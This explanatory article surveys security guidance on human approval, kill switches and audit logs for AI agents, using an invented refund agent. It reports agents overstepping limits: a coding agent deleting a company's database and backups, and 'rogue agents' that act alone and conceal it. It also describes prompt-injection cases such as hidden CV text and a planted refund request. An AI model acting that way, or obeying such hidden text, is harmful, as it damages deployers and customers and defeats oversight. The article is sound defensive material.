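# Human oversight, emergency shutdown and logging in security guidance for AI agents

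## AI agents and the three controls

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans steps and carries them out through software tools. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to read, an agent can also search a database, send an email, change a file or move money. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and do routine office tasks. The organisation that runs an agent is called its deployer, whether it built or bought the agent.

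AI agents take actions, so their mistakes can do damage before anyone reads their output. In their security guidance, government agencies and industry bodies therefore ask deployers for three controls: people who can approve or stop what an agent does, a way to shut it down in an emergency, and records of its actions.

### What an agent consists of

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the core parts of an AI agent. The model interprets a request and works out a plan. Instructions, written in ordinary language, set the agent's role and limits. Memory holds information from earlier steps, past conversations or outside sources. Tools connect the model to other software. The framework's current version also counts controls and logging among the core parts, which the first version did not.

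The model relies on a separate program to operate other software. It writes a request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and supplies details such as an order number, and the program carries it out. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) describes the usual loop. The model receives its instructions and the task, then replies with one or more tool calls. After the tools run, the model either makes more calls or writes a final answer, which ends the loop. Yagubyan limited the loop to ten rounds.

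An agent can also start another agent, known as a sub-agent, to do part of a task. The first agent can call the sub-agent much as it calls any other tool.

### One refund, step by step

A hypothetical retailer runs an agent that handles 2,000 refund requests a day. Of these, 1,700 are under $50, 270 are from $50 to $500, and 30 are above $500. The agent can read orders, send email, issue refunds, and edit or delete customer records.

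A customer emails a retailer to say that a $38 kettle arrived cracked. The model receives the email along with its instructions and makes four tool calls. The first looks up the order and returns the price and delivery date. The second sends the order number and the amount to the payment software, which issues the refund. The third adds a note to the customer's record, and the fourth sends the customer a confirmation. Nobody at the retailer has seen any of these calls. If the customer had made several claims that year, the agent might also have started a sub-agent, which would have made its own calls to read through the old orders.

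The calls carry very different risks. Looking up an order changes nothing, but the refund moves money, the note alters a record, and the retailer cannot unsend the email.

### The three controls

Human approval, or "human in the loop", means that the agent waits for a person's consent before it acts. Suppose a customer of the invented retailer wants $620 back for a sofa. The model produces the refund call as before, but the call reaches the payment software only after an employee has reviewed the claim and approved the refund.

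An emergency stop, or kill switch, halts an agent and ends its ability to act. Suppose the example refund agent starts paying every refund twice. Someone has to be able to halt it and cut off its access to payments, so that neither it nor any sub-agent can send more money.

An audit log is a protected record of each action, who or what took it, when, and with what result. In the kettle example, it would hold an entry for each of the four calls. Entries linked by a common label form a trace, which lets a reader follow one task through all its steps, tools and sub-agents.

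People approve an action before the agent takes it, can stop the agent during a run of actions, and use the log mainly afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, follows the same order. It calls for approval for decision-making steps, live monitoring and interruption while a task runs, and auditing and reversal once the task is over.

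The controls depend on each other. If the invented retailer requires approval only for requests above $500, a person sees 30 of the 2,000 daily requests, or 1.5%. The retailer depends on the stop and the log for the other 1,970. If requests arrive evenly around the clock, about 83 come in every hour, so a double-payment fault that starts at ten and ends with a stop at noon affects about 167 customers. The stop doesn't recover the money, so staff need the log to find out which customers received two payments and what to undo.

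They also need records to notice the fault. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) says that without good monitoring tools, the person who can shut down a fully autonomous agent can't tell when to do it. IMDA likewise puts real-time intervention first among its reasons for logging, ahead of debugging and regular audits. Real-time intervention only works if a person or a program reads the records while the agent is still running.

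### Approving and watching

Under human monitoring, or "human on the loop", the agent acts without waiting for approval while a person watches and can step in. If the person does nothing, perhaps because of a phone call, a refund still goes out, whereas it would not if the agent needed approval.

IMDA distinguishes four levels of human involvement. The last column of the table applies them to the invented refund agent, assuming for simplicity that every request ends in a refund and takes the same four calls as the kettle request.

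| Level | What the person does | Calls per day that wait for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | 8,000 |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, such as payments and database changes; can pause the agent or take over at any time | 4,000 |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount | 30, if the set amount is $500 |
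| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing; may audit the actions afterwards | 0 |

At thirty seconds per approval, the first level would take about 67 hours of staff time a day and the third 15 minutes. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too readily, which can make approval less effective even when there are enough staff to do it.

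Still, when fewer actions need approval, more errors take effect. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the human reviewer as a backstop for an unreliable agent. According to the paper, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it runs unattended. At a 90% success rate, the invented refund agent would mishandle 200 requests a day.

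IMDA's fourth level, "human observes", leaves unclear whether the human can intervene. IMDA drew its levels from the work of Feng, McDonald and Zhang, who describe five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their observer has only activity logs and an emergency off-switch as means of control. In describing its fourth level, IMDA mentions only that someone may audit the actions afterwards, although it recommends elsewhere that deployers be able to halt or terminate an agent. The level could therefore describe an employee at a live screen with a stop button, which is human monitoring, or an auditor who opens last month's records, which is not. A deployer who reports oversight at this level has not yet shown that anyone could intervene in time.

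Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from an agent's capability. A deployer can make a very capable agent ask before every step. IMDA distinguishes autonomy from what it calls action-space, which is what an agent's tools and permissions allow it to do. The invented retailer could reduce the agent's autonomy by requiring approval for every deletion of a customer record. Or it could remove the deletion tool, which would narrow the agent's action-space and make approval unnecessary.

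### Why ordinary software controls need changing

Companies already restrict access to their software, log its activity and know how to switch it off. Much of this also applies to agents, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise deployers to handle agents within their existing security frameworks. But some of the assumptions behind those frameworks do not hold for agents.

One assumption behind these controls is that people have time to react. In April 2026 a coding agent misread a routine task and deleted the main database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, and all its backups. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the outage lasted 30 hours. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the founder, Jeremy Crane,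 traced the loss to a single call to the company's cloud provider. If Crane is right, an emergency stop would not have helped, because there was no second step to interrupt, and only a check before the call could have saved the data.

Ordinary software acts just as fast as an AI agent, but a programmer writes down in advance when it will delete something, and colleagues can review that code before it runs. An agent can decide to delete something in the middle of another task, without anyone having written or reviewed a rule for it.

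Ordinary software also tends to do the same thing each time it gets the same input, which is why testing it works well. Yagubyan tested whether agents are as consistent. Six models each attempted 19 tasks ten times, for 1,140 runs in all. The tools were simulations that always returned the same answer to the same call, so any difference between runs had to come from the model. On a scale where 1 means identical across runs, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 on average, while the details the models passed to those tools scored 0.69. When the request was vague, the score for details fell to 0.52.

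Most of that variation looks harmless. A model might phrase a search differently or capitalise a name, and Yagubyan found no significant link between variation in details and failure at the task. But a refund amount is also a detail that a model passes to a tool, and the retailer can't accept any variation in it.

Yagubyan tested mostly models from 2024 and early 2025. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, with five runs per task, and set the models' adjustable randomness to zero wherever they could. One of their two test sets simulates airline customer service, including refunds. Even the recent models often failed to repeat a success on the same task. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation for every model, although the newest models broke the rules much less often than the older ones.

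The two studies differ somewhat on whether agents keep the same order of actions from run to run. Yagubyan found the order fairly stable, whereas Rabanser and colleagues found that agents pick similar kinds of action but vary the sequence. Yagubyan's tasks took only two or three calls on average, which may explain the difference. The sequence matters to a deployer because an agent can make the right calls in the wrong order, such as issuing a refund before checking the customer's order.

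All this makes a test that finds no problems less valuable and makes controls that operate every time the agent runs more important. Logging also matters more, because the agent may act differently when an investigator reruns a task to see what went wrong.

Delegation creates another kind of problem. Access systems generally tie an action to one user account, and IMDA notes that this works poorly when an agent acts for several people or starts its own sub-agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that operators cannot always see these chains of delegation, and that scattered logs make it hard to tell which component caused an error. Halting the hypothetical refund agent might leave a sub-agent running with its own access to payments.

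The agencies also describe a hypothetical case similar to the refund agent. A support-ticket agent keeps relying on permissions granted at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component connected to it, uses those stale permissions to reach customer accounts, and then moves on to the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions on each request would have prevented the attacker from using the stale permissions to reach customer accounts.

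Attackers can also try to redirect an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads, which is called prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the model to approve the candidate for interview. A customer of the invented retailer could similarly hide a request for $480, or for the deletion of someone's record, in a complaint about a kettle.

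The title refers to an older attack, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Developers can prevent this because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model doesn't separate them. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whether that text came from the deployer or from a stranger. David C concludes that prompt injection may never go away entirely, and advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. For the invented refund agent, anyone with the retailer's email address could be an attacker.

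Suppose the retailer's only safeguard is a line in the agent's instructions telling it to get human approval for any refund above $500. The model processes that line and the customer's email as one stream of text, so a well-crafted email may override the instruction. David C therefore favours limits that do not depend on the model. An attacker will probably need several attempts to get the wording right, so a run of failed tool calls in the log can expose the attack before it succeeds.

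## Which documents apply and how binding they are

Of the documents covered here, only the EU AI Act is law for private companies. Its human oversight and logging duties apply only to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, and they don't start until December 2027. The other documents are advice from government agencies and a community of security specialists, although a contract or a regulator can make that advice binding.

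Before designing anything, a deployer therefore needs to know who issued each document, who is supposed to follow it, and what happens to someone who doesn't. Dates matter too, because several of these documents changed during 2026 and others are still drafts or plans.

### Guidance written for agents

The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced it the same day. The guide is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies, and for those who build agents as well as those who run them. It mainly concerns agents built on language models, and covers both attacks on agents and harm that an agent causes by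 itself.

CISA calls the contents "actionable recommendations", and ignoring them does not in itself break any law. One recommendation is very restrictive, though. The agencies write that "organisations should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A deployer that takes this seriously has to decide whether to run the agent at all before deciding how to supervise it.

Singapore's framework is aimed more directly at organisations that want to deploy agents, whether they develop them in-house or buy them. It offers "emerging best practices", with no penalty for not following them. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026, updated it on 5 June, and calls the framework a living document. The current version incorporates comments from more than 60 companies and adds practices against automation bias, which a policy copied from the first version would lack. A contract that cites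 the framework should give the version and the date.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, a separate body, released a draft addendum on securing agentic AI for public consultation in October 2025. IMDA's framework still cited it as a draft in June 2026. The draft indicates what the agency is likely to recommend, but deployers shouldn't promise to comply with it.

The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (December 2025) comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit community that publishes free guidance on software security. No government backs it. Project leaders Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario describe hundreds of contributors and a review board with members from NIST, Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute, but it is not a NIST document.

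The OWASP list also differs from the other guidance in that it names ten risks and suggests ways to reduce each one. The risks include attackers redirecting an agent's goal, agents misusing legitimate tools, and "rogue agents" that act on their own and conceal it. The list also covers human-agent trust exploitation, where a confident explanation misleads a person into approving something harmful. Builders can use the list to check for threats they have forgotten. It is less suited to proving compliance, since a company can say it has addressed a risk even if it did so badly.

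Australia has a second document, which is easy to confuse with the first. On 4 June 2026 the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2026) announced an agentic AI addendum to the technical standard for AI in the Australian government. The addendum covers human oversight, real-time monitoring and ways to intervene in a system or shut it down safely. It addresses government agencies only. Private Australian companies are among the intended readers of the six-agency guide, but they can ignore the addendum unless they want to sell agents to the government.

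The announcement is less clear about how strictly the addendum binds those agencies. DTA writes that the addendum "sets clear expectations", which sounds like an instruction, but also calls it guidance and "a best practice approach". To find out which parts it must follow, an Australian agency would have to check the underlying standard and the government's policy on responsible use of AI, which the addendum complements.

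### Where NIST's work stands

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes many of the security documents that American organisations use, but it has not yet published a set of security controls for AI agents.

NIST's newer pages are also hard to find, because they no longer use the term "AI". An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US departments and agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the State Department extended the change to emails, speeches, websites and job titles, but preserved legal language and historical records. NIST now uses "SI agent" for the same kind of system it called an "AI agent" last year, so a search needs both terms.

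On 17 February 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three lines of work: helping industry develop standards for agents, supporting open protocols, and researching agents' security and identity. NIST promised guidelines "in the months ahead" and asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on agent identity by 2 April. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the intended output as "voluntary guidelines" that will inform industry-led standards. The initiative is a work programme and places no requirements on deployers. The work on identity continues, and on 27 October Booth (2026) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in a NIST series on how agents identify themselves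 and get permission to act.

The other project matters more for the three controls. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, each with a code, such as AC-06 for least privilege (giving users and programs only the access they need) and AU-02 for event logging. US federal agencies must select controls from it, and many companies also draw on it. NIST also publishes baselines, which are ready-made selections for systems where a failure would do low, moderate or high damage. An overlay adapts a baseline to a particular situation. It can add or change controls, fill in values the catalogue leaves open, and explain how a control works in that setting.

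NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced overlays for AI in August 2025, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. NIST describes the multi-agent case as agents "working in concert" toward complex goals with limited human supervision. The hypothetical refund agent would count as a single agent at first, and as part of a multi-agent system once it began handing old orders to a sub-agent.

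NIST first aimed to release a public draft of one overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In a January 2026 outline of the planned volumes, it moved the first drafts to April to June 2026 (NIST, 2026). The two agent overlays now share the last volume, NISTIR 8605D, which follows volumes on predictive AI, generative AI and AI developers. NIST planned to finish the whole series in 2027, "pending available resources".

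On 20 October 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed both agent overlays as proposed. The overlay text available there for download was the January outline, which covers predictive AI, such as software that forecasts when a machine will need repair. If a vendor advertises an agent as compliant with NIST's agent overlay, the buyer can ask which text the vendor means.

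Even a finished overlay will only supplement an existing security programme. In the January outline, NIST assumes that the organisation already runs the moderate baseline, so each overlay adds only what that kind of AI needs. A retailer that has never used SP 800-53 would first have to build that baseline or find an equivalent. NIST asked for comments on this assumption and may change it. It also says organisations may use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as suit them.

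NIST's published guidance is narrower. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, contains ten voluntary practices, including shutting down unwanted activity and keeping evidence of it. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but it "may also apply to deployers of such SI agents".

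The agencies define a control incident as a significant action that breaks the operator's rules or safeguards and that nobody instructed the agent to take. If the refund agent began paying customers twice on its own, against the retailer's rules, that could qualify, and the agencies mention unauthorised financial transactions as an example. But if a customer hid a request for $480 in a complaint about a kettle and the agent paid it, the payment would fall outside the definition because the agent was following an attacker's instruction. A retailer that copied the definition into its incident plan would therefore leave out prompt injection.

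NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report in November on a workshop with more than 400 participants. The report records the participants' views and sets no requirements. Planned work on incidents includes an update of NIST's incident response guidelines and a clearer division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users.

### The EU AI Act and its new dates

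The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies directly in every EU country. It places duties on providers, who develop a system or have it developed and supply it under their own name, and on deployers, who use it. For high-risk systems, these duties include human oversight and logging. Companies that breach these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms.

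A system can be high-risk in two ways. Its use may be listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment and credit scoring. Or the system may be a regulated product covered by Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of the Annex III duties by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. Many older guides to the Act still give the earlier date. The main reasons the legislators gave were delays to the technical standards and to the national authorities meant to supervise the rules. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a law firm's summary, dates the change to 27 July 2026 and stresses that duties already in force stayed in force. Another law firm's markup of the full text, Osborne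 Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the old and new wording.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions, including the duty on staff knowledge of AI (since amended), and the first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
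| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for the products in Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The last row reflects an exemption for high-risk systems that were already on the market or in use before their start date. The Act's high-risk duties apply to these systems only if their design changes significantly afterwards. For public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030. The exemption suits agents poorly because deployers usually swap in new models and add tools every few months, and each such change could count as a significant design change. A company that plans to rely on the exemption should record what its agent consisted of on the start date.

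The amended Act also mentions "Agentic AI" by name in Annex XIV, a list of codes that authorities use to identify which kinds of AI an assessment body is competent to examine. This listing doesn't make agents high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk because Annex III covers recruitment, and a screening program that isn't an agent would be high-risk for the same reason.

### Reading force from the wording

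In technical standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. Legislators use "shall" in much the same way. "Consider" is weaker than "should", because following it only means thinking about something.

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds. If a law says the retailer "shall" be able to halt the agent, the retailer has no choice. If a guide says it "should", the retailer may decide otherwise, though an auditor will probably want a written reason. If the guide says the retailer should "consider" a means of halting the agent, meeting minutes showing that someone raised the idea might be enough to show compliance.

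Even a "shall" binds only the people it addresses. The order behind NIST's new vocabulary says that executive departments and agencies "shall" use "super intelligence", so the State Department must use the term, but the retailer can go on writing "AI". Likewise, a "shall" in a voluntary standard binds only those who have claimed or promised to follow it.

Whether a sentence in an EU law is binding also depends on where it appears. The articles create duties, while the numbered paragraphs at the front, known as recitals, explain the reasons for the law and help courts interpret it. Recitals mostly use "should" and create no duties themselves. For example, a recital of the 2026 amendment explains that it is appropriate to start the Annex III duties on 2 December 2027, and the amended Article 113 provides that they "shall apply" from that date. The legal basis for the date is therefore Article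 113, not the recital.

The words after "shall" can matter as much as "shall" itself. Article 4 of the Act used to oblige providers and deployers to take measures to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The amended article still says "shall", so the duty is still binding, but it is much easier to fulfil. Providers and deployers must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and the article states that they needn't guarantee any particular level.

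Guidance often has the opposite problem, because its wording sounds more binding than it is. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call human oversight and monitoring "essential prerequisites", and their guide has an appendix of security prerequisites to meet before an organisation introduces agents. But the prerequisites they list are recommended practices, and the agencies attach no consequence to skipping them. The phrase shows how much weight the six agencies put on oversight, but it doesn't create a duty, and a deployer who tells a board or a customer that it does is overstating the case.

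NIST, NSA and CISA describe their document as voluntary in its first sentence, but they write in commands, such as "Build mechanisms to rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity". IMDA writes in its summary that organisations "should" take steps to ensure human accountability, but that they "could" make an agent's actions traceable through identity management and access controls. Readers deciding what to do first can take this difference as a hint about IMDA's priorities, though probably a weak one, because the summary is brief and the verbs may be a matter of style.

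### How voluntary guidance gains force

The simplest way to make a guidance document binding is a contract. If the retailer buys its refund agent from a vendor, the contract can require the vendor to follow a particular document, so that failing to follow it is a breach. This works only if the clause is precise. "The supplier follows the OWASP Top 10" is hard for a court or an auditor to apply, because the document is a list of risks. A better clause names the version and the individual practices, and replaces "should" with "shall".

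Large buyers do the same through procurement. The US Defense Department, for example, has for years used its contracts to require suppliers that hold certain sensitive information to follow NIST's SP 800-171, which companies outside such contracts are free to ignore. Something similar could happen with Australia's addendum. A government agency that has to be able to pause or stop an agent will need a product that allows it, and the tender is the obvious place to ask for one.

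NIST guidance can also gain force through auditors and supervisors. Pillsbury, a US law firm, notes that NIST's frameworks are not binding regulations but often shape what supervisors expect, what buyers ask for and what an industry treats as good practice, most of all in closely regulated fields like finance. It expects the agent initiative to have a similar effect on how companies vet their vendors. The general point is plausible and fits the defence example, but Pillsbury gives no case of a supervisor acting on NIST guidance. It was also writing to encourage clients to comment on NIST's plans, before NIST had produced any controls for agents.

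There is evidence that companies use OWASP's work on agents, but not that anyone enforces it. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that Microsoft and NVIDIA refer to OWASP's earlier agent guidance in their own publications, and that GoDaddy, the domain name registrar, runs a naming service for agents based on an OWASP proposal. These are the project's own examples of its success. Such use makes it more likely that a retailer will find OWASP's terms in a vendor's documentation, which would make it easier to hold the vendor to them.

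Under EU law, following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but a high-risk system that conforms to one counts as complying with the legal requirements the standard covers, once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. A company that doesn't follow the standard has to show by itself that it complies, which can make the standard hard to avoid in practice.

According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. A deployer preparing for December 2027 therefore has to work mainly from the articles of the Act.

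A company can also bind itself by adopting guidance as internal policy. If the retailer's board does this with IMDA's framework, its auditors will test against it, and staff will have to follow each "should" or explain why they didn't. This is probably the most common way such guidance comes to matter. It also gives the deployer the most control, because the deployer can leave out the parts that don't fit.

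### The documents side by side

| Document | Addressee | Force | Controls covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Governments, critical infrastructure and companies that build or run agents | Recommendations | All three |
| Model framework 1.5, IMDA | Organisations deploying agents, built or bought | Best practice, open to revision | All three |
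| Addendum on securing agentic AI, Cyber Security Agency of Singapore | Organisations securing agents | None while in draft | Depends on the final text |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications, OWASP | Builders and defenders of agents | Community guidance | All three, as ways to reduce particular risks |
| Agentic AI addendum, DTA | Australian government agencies | Government guidance; check the underlying standard and policy | Oversight and shutdown, with live monitoring |
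| Key practices on incidents, NIST, NSA and CISA | Those training or evaluating highly capable agents; possibly deployers | Voluntary | Shutdown and records |
| Agent overlays, NIST | Organisations that already use SP 800-53 | None yet; unpublished | Not yet known |
| High-risk rules, EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Law, from December 2027 or August 2028 | All three |

### Which of them reach the refund agent

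Suppose the invented retailer is an American company that also sells to customers in the EU. The AI Act can apply to it because the Act covers companies outside the EU when people in the EU use or receive their AI systems' output. Whether the high-risk rules apply depends on what the agent does.

The product route clearly doesn't apply to a refund agent, because the agent isn't part of a medical device or a lift and nobody relies on it to keep people safe. The recitals of the 2026 amendment explain that a system meant only for purposes such as service efficiency, automation or convenience has no safety function.

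The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the main high-risk areas in Annex III, including education, employment, biometric identification, critical infrastructure and access to essential services. Refund decisions come closest to the last area because they affect a customer's money. But the Annex limits that area to specific cases, such as public benefits, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, and emergency calls. Deciding whether to refund a customer $38 for a cracked kettle isn't one of them. The amount doesn't change this, so the 30 daily requests above $500 are no more high-risk under the Act than the other 1,970.

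So the high-risk duties on oversight and logging won't apply to the refund agent, in December 2027 or later, but some other duties already do. The retailer must support its staff's knowledge of AI, and EU data protection law covers the customer records that the agent reads, edits and deletes. Under the Act, the provider must also ensure that customers know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. This duty falls on the retailer if it built the agent itself.

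A small extension could change the answer. If the retailer let the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent might be assessing creditworthiness, which is in Annex III. If the retailer used the agent to score the employees who approve large refunds, and used the scores to judge their performance, that would be an employment use, and the system could be high-risk even though refunds are not. Whoever approves new features for the agent needs to repeat this test for each one, which is easy to forget when the feature is one more tool in a list.

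No binding rules cover the three controls, so the retailer has to choose which guidance to follow. IMDA's framework and the six-agency guide fit best because both address companies that run agents and cover all three controls. The retailer can use the OWASP list to check for threats it has missed. The incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA fit less well because those agencies had powerful, long-running systems in mind, while the refund agent makes about four calls per request. Australia's addendum doesn't apply.

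Under the six-agency guide, the retailer has to decide whether the agent's task is low-risk and non-sensitive. Paying $38 for a kettle plausibly qualifies, but permission to delete any customer record or send unlimited amounts of money plausibly doesn't. On a strict reading, the retailer shouldn't run the agent as it stands. It could bring most of the work within the recommendation by removing the deletion tool and capping the refunds the agent can issue alone. Or it could keep the agent as it is and record why it is departing from the agencies' advice. No law on agents requires that record, but an auditor or a large customer may well ask for it.

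## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

A deployer can decide where to require approval by listing everything the agent can do, rating each action, and sorting the actions into three groups: those the agent may take freely, those that need a person's approval, and those the agent may not take. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend the rating step. Two companies described in IMDA's framework, Dayos and Tencent, sort their agents' actions into similar groups.

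### Listing and rating the actions

The list should cover every action the agent's permissions allow, which is often more than its job requires. The invented retailer might describe its agent's job as answering refund requests, but the agent can also change a customer's address, email anyone, and delete any customer record. An attacker who takes control of the agent can do all of these things.

Some combinations of actions need their own approval rule. Sotiropoulos (2026) warns in *Agentic Security* that an agent can use legitimate tools in a harmful sequence without breaking any rule about a single tool. Reading an order and sending an email are each harmless alone, but an agent that does both can email one customer's order details to another customer.

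Some agents can take too many different actions for anyone to list every one that needs approval. IMDA describes "computer use" agents, which work through an ordinary screen and browser and can do nearly anything a person could do there. The deployer has to restrict which sites and accounts such an agent can reach before a list of actions is much use.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners name potential impact, likelihood and reversibility as the factors for rating actions, but don't provide a scale. IMDA gives more detail, saying that impact depends on how much error the business can tolerate, whether the agent handles sensitive data, and whether it can change things or only read them. It says errors are more likely when the agent plans its own steps, the task is complex, or the agent reads material from outside the organisation.

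Ranking actions by impact multiplied by likelihood can hide the worst cases. Suppose one request in ten leads to a wrong refund of $30, and one in 100,000 leads to a loss of $300,000. Both average $3 per request. The retailer can budget for the small losses, but at 2,000 requests a day, the large one would happen about once every 50 days, and a small company might not survive it.

Likelihood is also hard to estimate when someone is attacking the agent, because the attacker chooses the action. If designers follow David C's advice and assume that an attacker has direct access to the agent's tools, a low error rate in testing does not justify letting the agent delete records without a person's approval.

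Whether an action can be undone depends partly on the deployer. The retailer can undo a deletion if it keeps a copy that the agent can't reach. PocketOS had no such copy when its agent deleted the database and the backups together. Other actions can't be undone whatever the deployer does, and IMDA gives the example of emails to people outside the organisation. IMDA also points out that a change is harder to undo once it has created an obligation, such as a contract or a sale.

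For the invented refund agent, the finished list might look like this.

| Action | Impact | Likelihood of error | Can the retailer undo it? | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order a customer asks about | Low | Low | Nothing to undo | Free |
| Add a note to a customer record | Low | Low | Yes | Free |
| Send a standard confirmation to the address on the order | Low | Low | No | Free |
| Send any other email | Moderate; could leak customer data | Moderate | No | Approval |
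| Issue a refund up to a set amount | Low for each refund | Moderate | Sometimes | Free, with limits on totals |
| Issue a refund above that amount | High | Moderate | Sometimes | Approval |
| Change a customer's address or contact details | High; could help a fraudster | Moderate | Yes, but perhaps too late | Approval |
| Delete a customer record | High | Low | Only from a separate copy | Prohibited |

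The retailer started with four permissions and ended up with eight entries. If it hadn't separated standard emails from other emails, it would have had to review all 2,000 confirmations a day or let the agent write anything to anyone without review.

The groups only matter if something other than the model's instructions enforces them. New tools also need a rule from the start. IMDA suggests denying an action by default when no approval policy covers it or when the approvers can't be reached. A new tool would then stay unusable until someone had rated it.

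### Removing powers the agent doesn't need

Before deciding who should approve an action, a deployer can ask whether the agent needs to be able to take it. OWASP calls the underlying principle "least agency". HUMAN Security's *The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025) describes it as one of two design principles that OWASP presents before the ten risks, and defines it as giving an agent no more autonomy than the business problem justifies. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines it as the minimum autonomy an agent needs for "safe, bounded tasks".

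Least agency goes further than least privilege, which limits only an agent's access, by also limiting how much the agent decides for itself. A refund agent with access only to the payment software would satisfy least privilege, but it could still be free to decide who gets how much. Under least agency, the retailer would also ask whether a fixed rule could set the amount. If the order shows that a kettle cost $38, ordinary software can fill in that amount, and the model never has to write the number.

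The principle grew out of a concern that OWASP calls "excessive agency". Sotiropoulos and colleagues say their project had raised this concern before it began the list for agents. OWASP's separate list for language model applications now ranks excessive agency third of ten risks, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

Sotiropoulos recommends giving tools a strict scope, requiring approval for each action, and avoiding broad privileges and open-ended tools. One of his examples is a tool that accepts requests such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker persuades the agent that valid records are old, and the agent deletes them and then emails the affected data out of the company. A reviewer might well approve the request, because cleaning up old items sounds routine. The deletion tool in the refund example poses the same risk, and the retailer would lose nothing by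 removing it, because refunding a kettle never requires deleting a customer.

### How the documents' criteria compare

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators must decide when an action needs approval and must not delegate that decision to the agent. The agencies don't explain why in that passage, but prompt injection is an obvious reason. If an agent decides whether a refund is risky, an attacker can use injected instructions to convince it that the refund is safe.

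The agencies also recommend that agents stop and turn to a human reviewer when a situation is uncertain. Under the two recommendations, an agent may ask for more reviews than its rules require, but it may not skip a required one.

The agencies want a person to approve any high-impact action and any action where an error would have serious consequences. Their examples are system resets, "network egress" and the deletion of critical records. They also say that a request to delete logs or audit records should be quarantined until a person approves it. In their example, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

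Network egress means traffic leaving the organisation's network. That includes every confirmation email to a customer, so on a literal reading a person would have to approve all 2,000 a day. The agencies probably mean data going to unfamiliar destinations or in unusual amounts, but they don't say so. A deployer that adopts this criterion needs to add its own list of permitted destinations.

IMDA offers four kinds of case for approval:

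- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing something that may create legal liability.
- Irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments.
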